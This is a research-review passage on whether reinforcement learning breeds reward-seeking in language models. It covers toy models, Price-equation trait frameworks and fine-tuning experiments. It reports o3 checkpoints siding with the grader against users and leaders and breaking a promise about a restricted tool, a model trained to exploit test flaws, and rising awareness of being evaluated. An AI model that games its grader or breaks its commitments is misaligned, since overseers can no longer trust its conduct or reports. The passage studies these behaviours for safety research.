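With 10 environments, the reward-seeking skill improves in proportion to 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, and each local skill in proportion to 0.99. The local skills improve faster, so S − L becomes negative and reward-seeking becomes rarer. With 200 environments, the figures are 2.0 and 0.99. Reward-seeking improves faster and becomes more common, which gives it still more practice. The two rates are equal when Np = 1 − p, which gives N = 99 for p = 0.01.

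The table gives the approximate number of environments above which reward-seeking wins if training continues long enough. A head start lowers this number.

| Initial share of reward-seeking attempts | Both skills start at 20% | Reward-seeking starts at 50%, local skill at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 300 |

*Physics of RL* finds that making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start raises the required number of environments about tenfold. The boundary is close to a straight line when the initial probability and the number of environments are both on logarithmic scales. The post finds the same kind of relation when it simulates up to 10,000 differing environments, with less transfer between less similar ones. Those simulations are little guide to the actual number of environments needed, because the post rescales the distances between environments to keep the results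 in a convenient range.

The result depends heavily on reward-seeking transferring better than local skills. If both transferred equally well, all three rates would grow by the same factor, and adding environments would only speed up training. The equations also leave out useful general skills. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic helps in many environments without being reward-seeking. The equations would favour arithmetic, or careful reading of instructions, just as readily if it had the same transfer and initial advantage as reward-seeking. They show why a general habit might displace local ones, but give no reason to expect that habit to be reward-seeking.

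The two skills may also depend on each other. Knowing that a grader will run certain tests doesn't help a model that can't write the code to pass them. The post assumes that practice at the local skill doesn't help reward-seeking attempts, and notes that reward-seeking would be more likely to win if it did. Another comment suggests the opposite could happen if reward-seeking adds little to the local skill it relies on, because training might then just improve the local skill. Experiments would have to show which effect is stronger, and the post presents its model as untested.

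### Measuring how training changes a trait

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues predict that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction comes from Trait Selection Decomposition, their framework for studying why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A trait is any property of a model's behaviour or internal activity that researchers can score, such as how often the model flatters the user. The framework breaks a change in a trait's frequency down into the training pressures behind it and measures those pressures. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines and models.

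The toy model above suggests one reason varied training may favour reward-seeking. If the total number of updates is fixed, each of N environments gets 1/N of them. Every update can strengthen reward-seeking that transfers fully, while a local skill is strengthened only by updates from its own environment. In the worked case with 100 environments, reward-seeking in 1% of attempts gets about as much useful practice as a local habit used 99% of the time. But fixed compute also slows the whole process, so training may end before reward-seeking becomes common.

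Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, developed a separate framework based on the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. Let s be the trait score of a prompt and response, and ω the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average score T is

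ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ ω·Δs ]

The first term, selection, is positive when the update shifts probability towards responses that score high on the trait. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same response, which can happen when the trait is a pattern in the model's internal activity. For a trait visible in the text, the second term is zero, because a flattering response is equally flattering whichever checkpoint generated it.

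For example, suppose 20% of responses repeat a user's suggestion. An update multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of all other responses by 0.975. The covariance between this trait and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the trait's frequency rises from 20% to 22%. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking when the reward does not explicitly target the trait, but the frequency rises by the same amount either way.

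In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained with a GRPO-style method on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time gets twice as much reward on average as guessing at random, so a model that is weak at arithmetic gains by copying.

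The estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes. This confirms that sampling can estimate the equation's terms accurately, but it doesn't test a causal theory, because the equation is an identity that holds for any update. The equation also requires the model's probabilities after the update, so it can't by itself forecast which traits will spread. The experiment varied how reliable the suggestions were but used only one kind of task, so it doesn't show what happens when training covers more environments.

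### Do models side with the grader more as training continues?

Testing for reward-seeking is difficult because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. Telling a model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else is unreliable, since a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks.

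Some of these documents described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences matters. If the documents had described only the grader's preferences, a model trying to help users might have used comprehensions, assuming that users liked them too.

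The researchers applied this method to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They used three style choices and 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the trend concerns the grader in particular. Its strength varied between evaluations.

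A further test looked at honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

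| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it much less honest than it already was. It became far more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is a reason to doubt that it would stay honest without a grader.

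*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports the same pattern in a second honesty test, which concerns falsifying regulatory reports. The team also checked the method on models with known habits. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap grew much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the habit less strongly. These checks make it more likely that the method detects reward-seeking and not just a general tendency to follow the documents.

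### Why might OLMo 3 differ?

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate on OLMo 3 in an attempt made during a course called ARENA. OLMo 3's developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, so anyone can make the comparison.

The two training runs differ in several ways that could matter. The o3 run was part of developing a frontier model and almost certainly used far more compute. OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning and DPO could have changed how often it reasoned about graders before RLVR began. OpenAI has not published the mix of tasks in the o3 run, so outsiders cannot check whether it was more varied than OLMo 3's. In the toy model, a lower initial share of reward-seeking, fewer environments or shorter training could each explain the negative result.

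The measurement may also work less well on OLMo 3. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the document training because models could repeat the new beliefs when asked but often didn't use them in later tasks. A model that never applies such a belief will show no gap, even if it seeks reward in other circumstances.

Another comparison suggests that RLVR affects how OLMo 3 responds to signs of a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the model's remarks that it might be under evaluation became more common during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during DPO and rose again during RLVR. These remarks roughly doubled between the 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, which differ only in that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. This does not contradict the failed replication, because noticing a test is different from siding with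 its grader, but it does mean that a longer run could give a different result.

### More variety or more training?

The o3 checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they received, and the OLMo 3 comparison uses a model before and after RLVR. Neither comparison varies the number of environments while holding the amount of training fixed. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow partly because it scores well across many environments, but longer training in a few environments could also have produced their o3 trend.

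The coin game does test variety, and more variety made the wrong goal less likely. This is consistent with the prediction about reward-seeking, because moving the coin makes "run right" fail, while a habit of finding out what earns reward works wherever the coin is. The prediction that variety favours this habit in language models rests mainly on theory so far.

*Physics of RL* outlines an experiment to test whether a model that starts out reasoning about reward less often needs more training environments before reward-seeking takes over. Researchers would build environments in which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, use supervised fine-tuning to set how often the model reasons that way, and then train copies on different numbers of environments. If every copy received the same number of updates, the grader gap would show whether variety had changed the models' actions as well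 as their reasoning.
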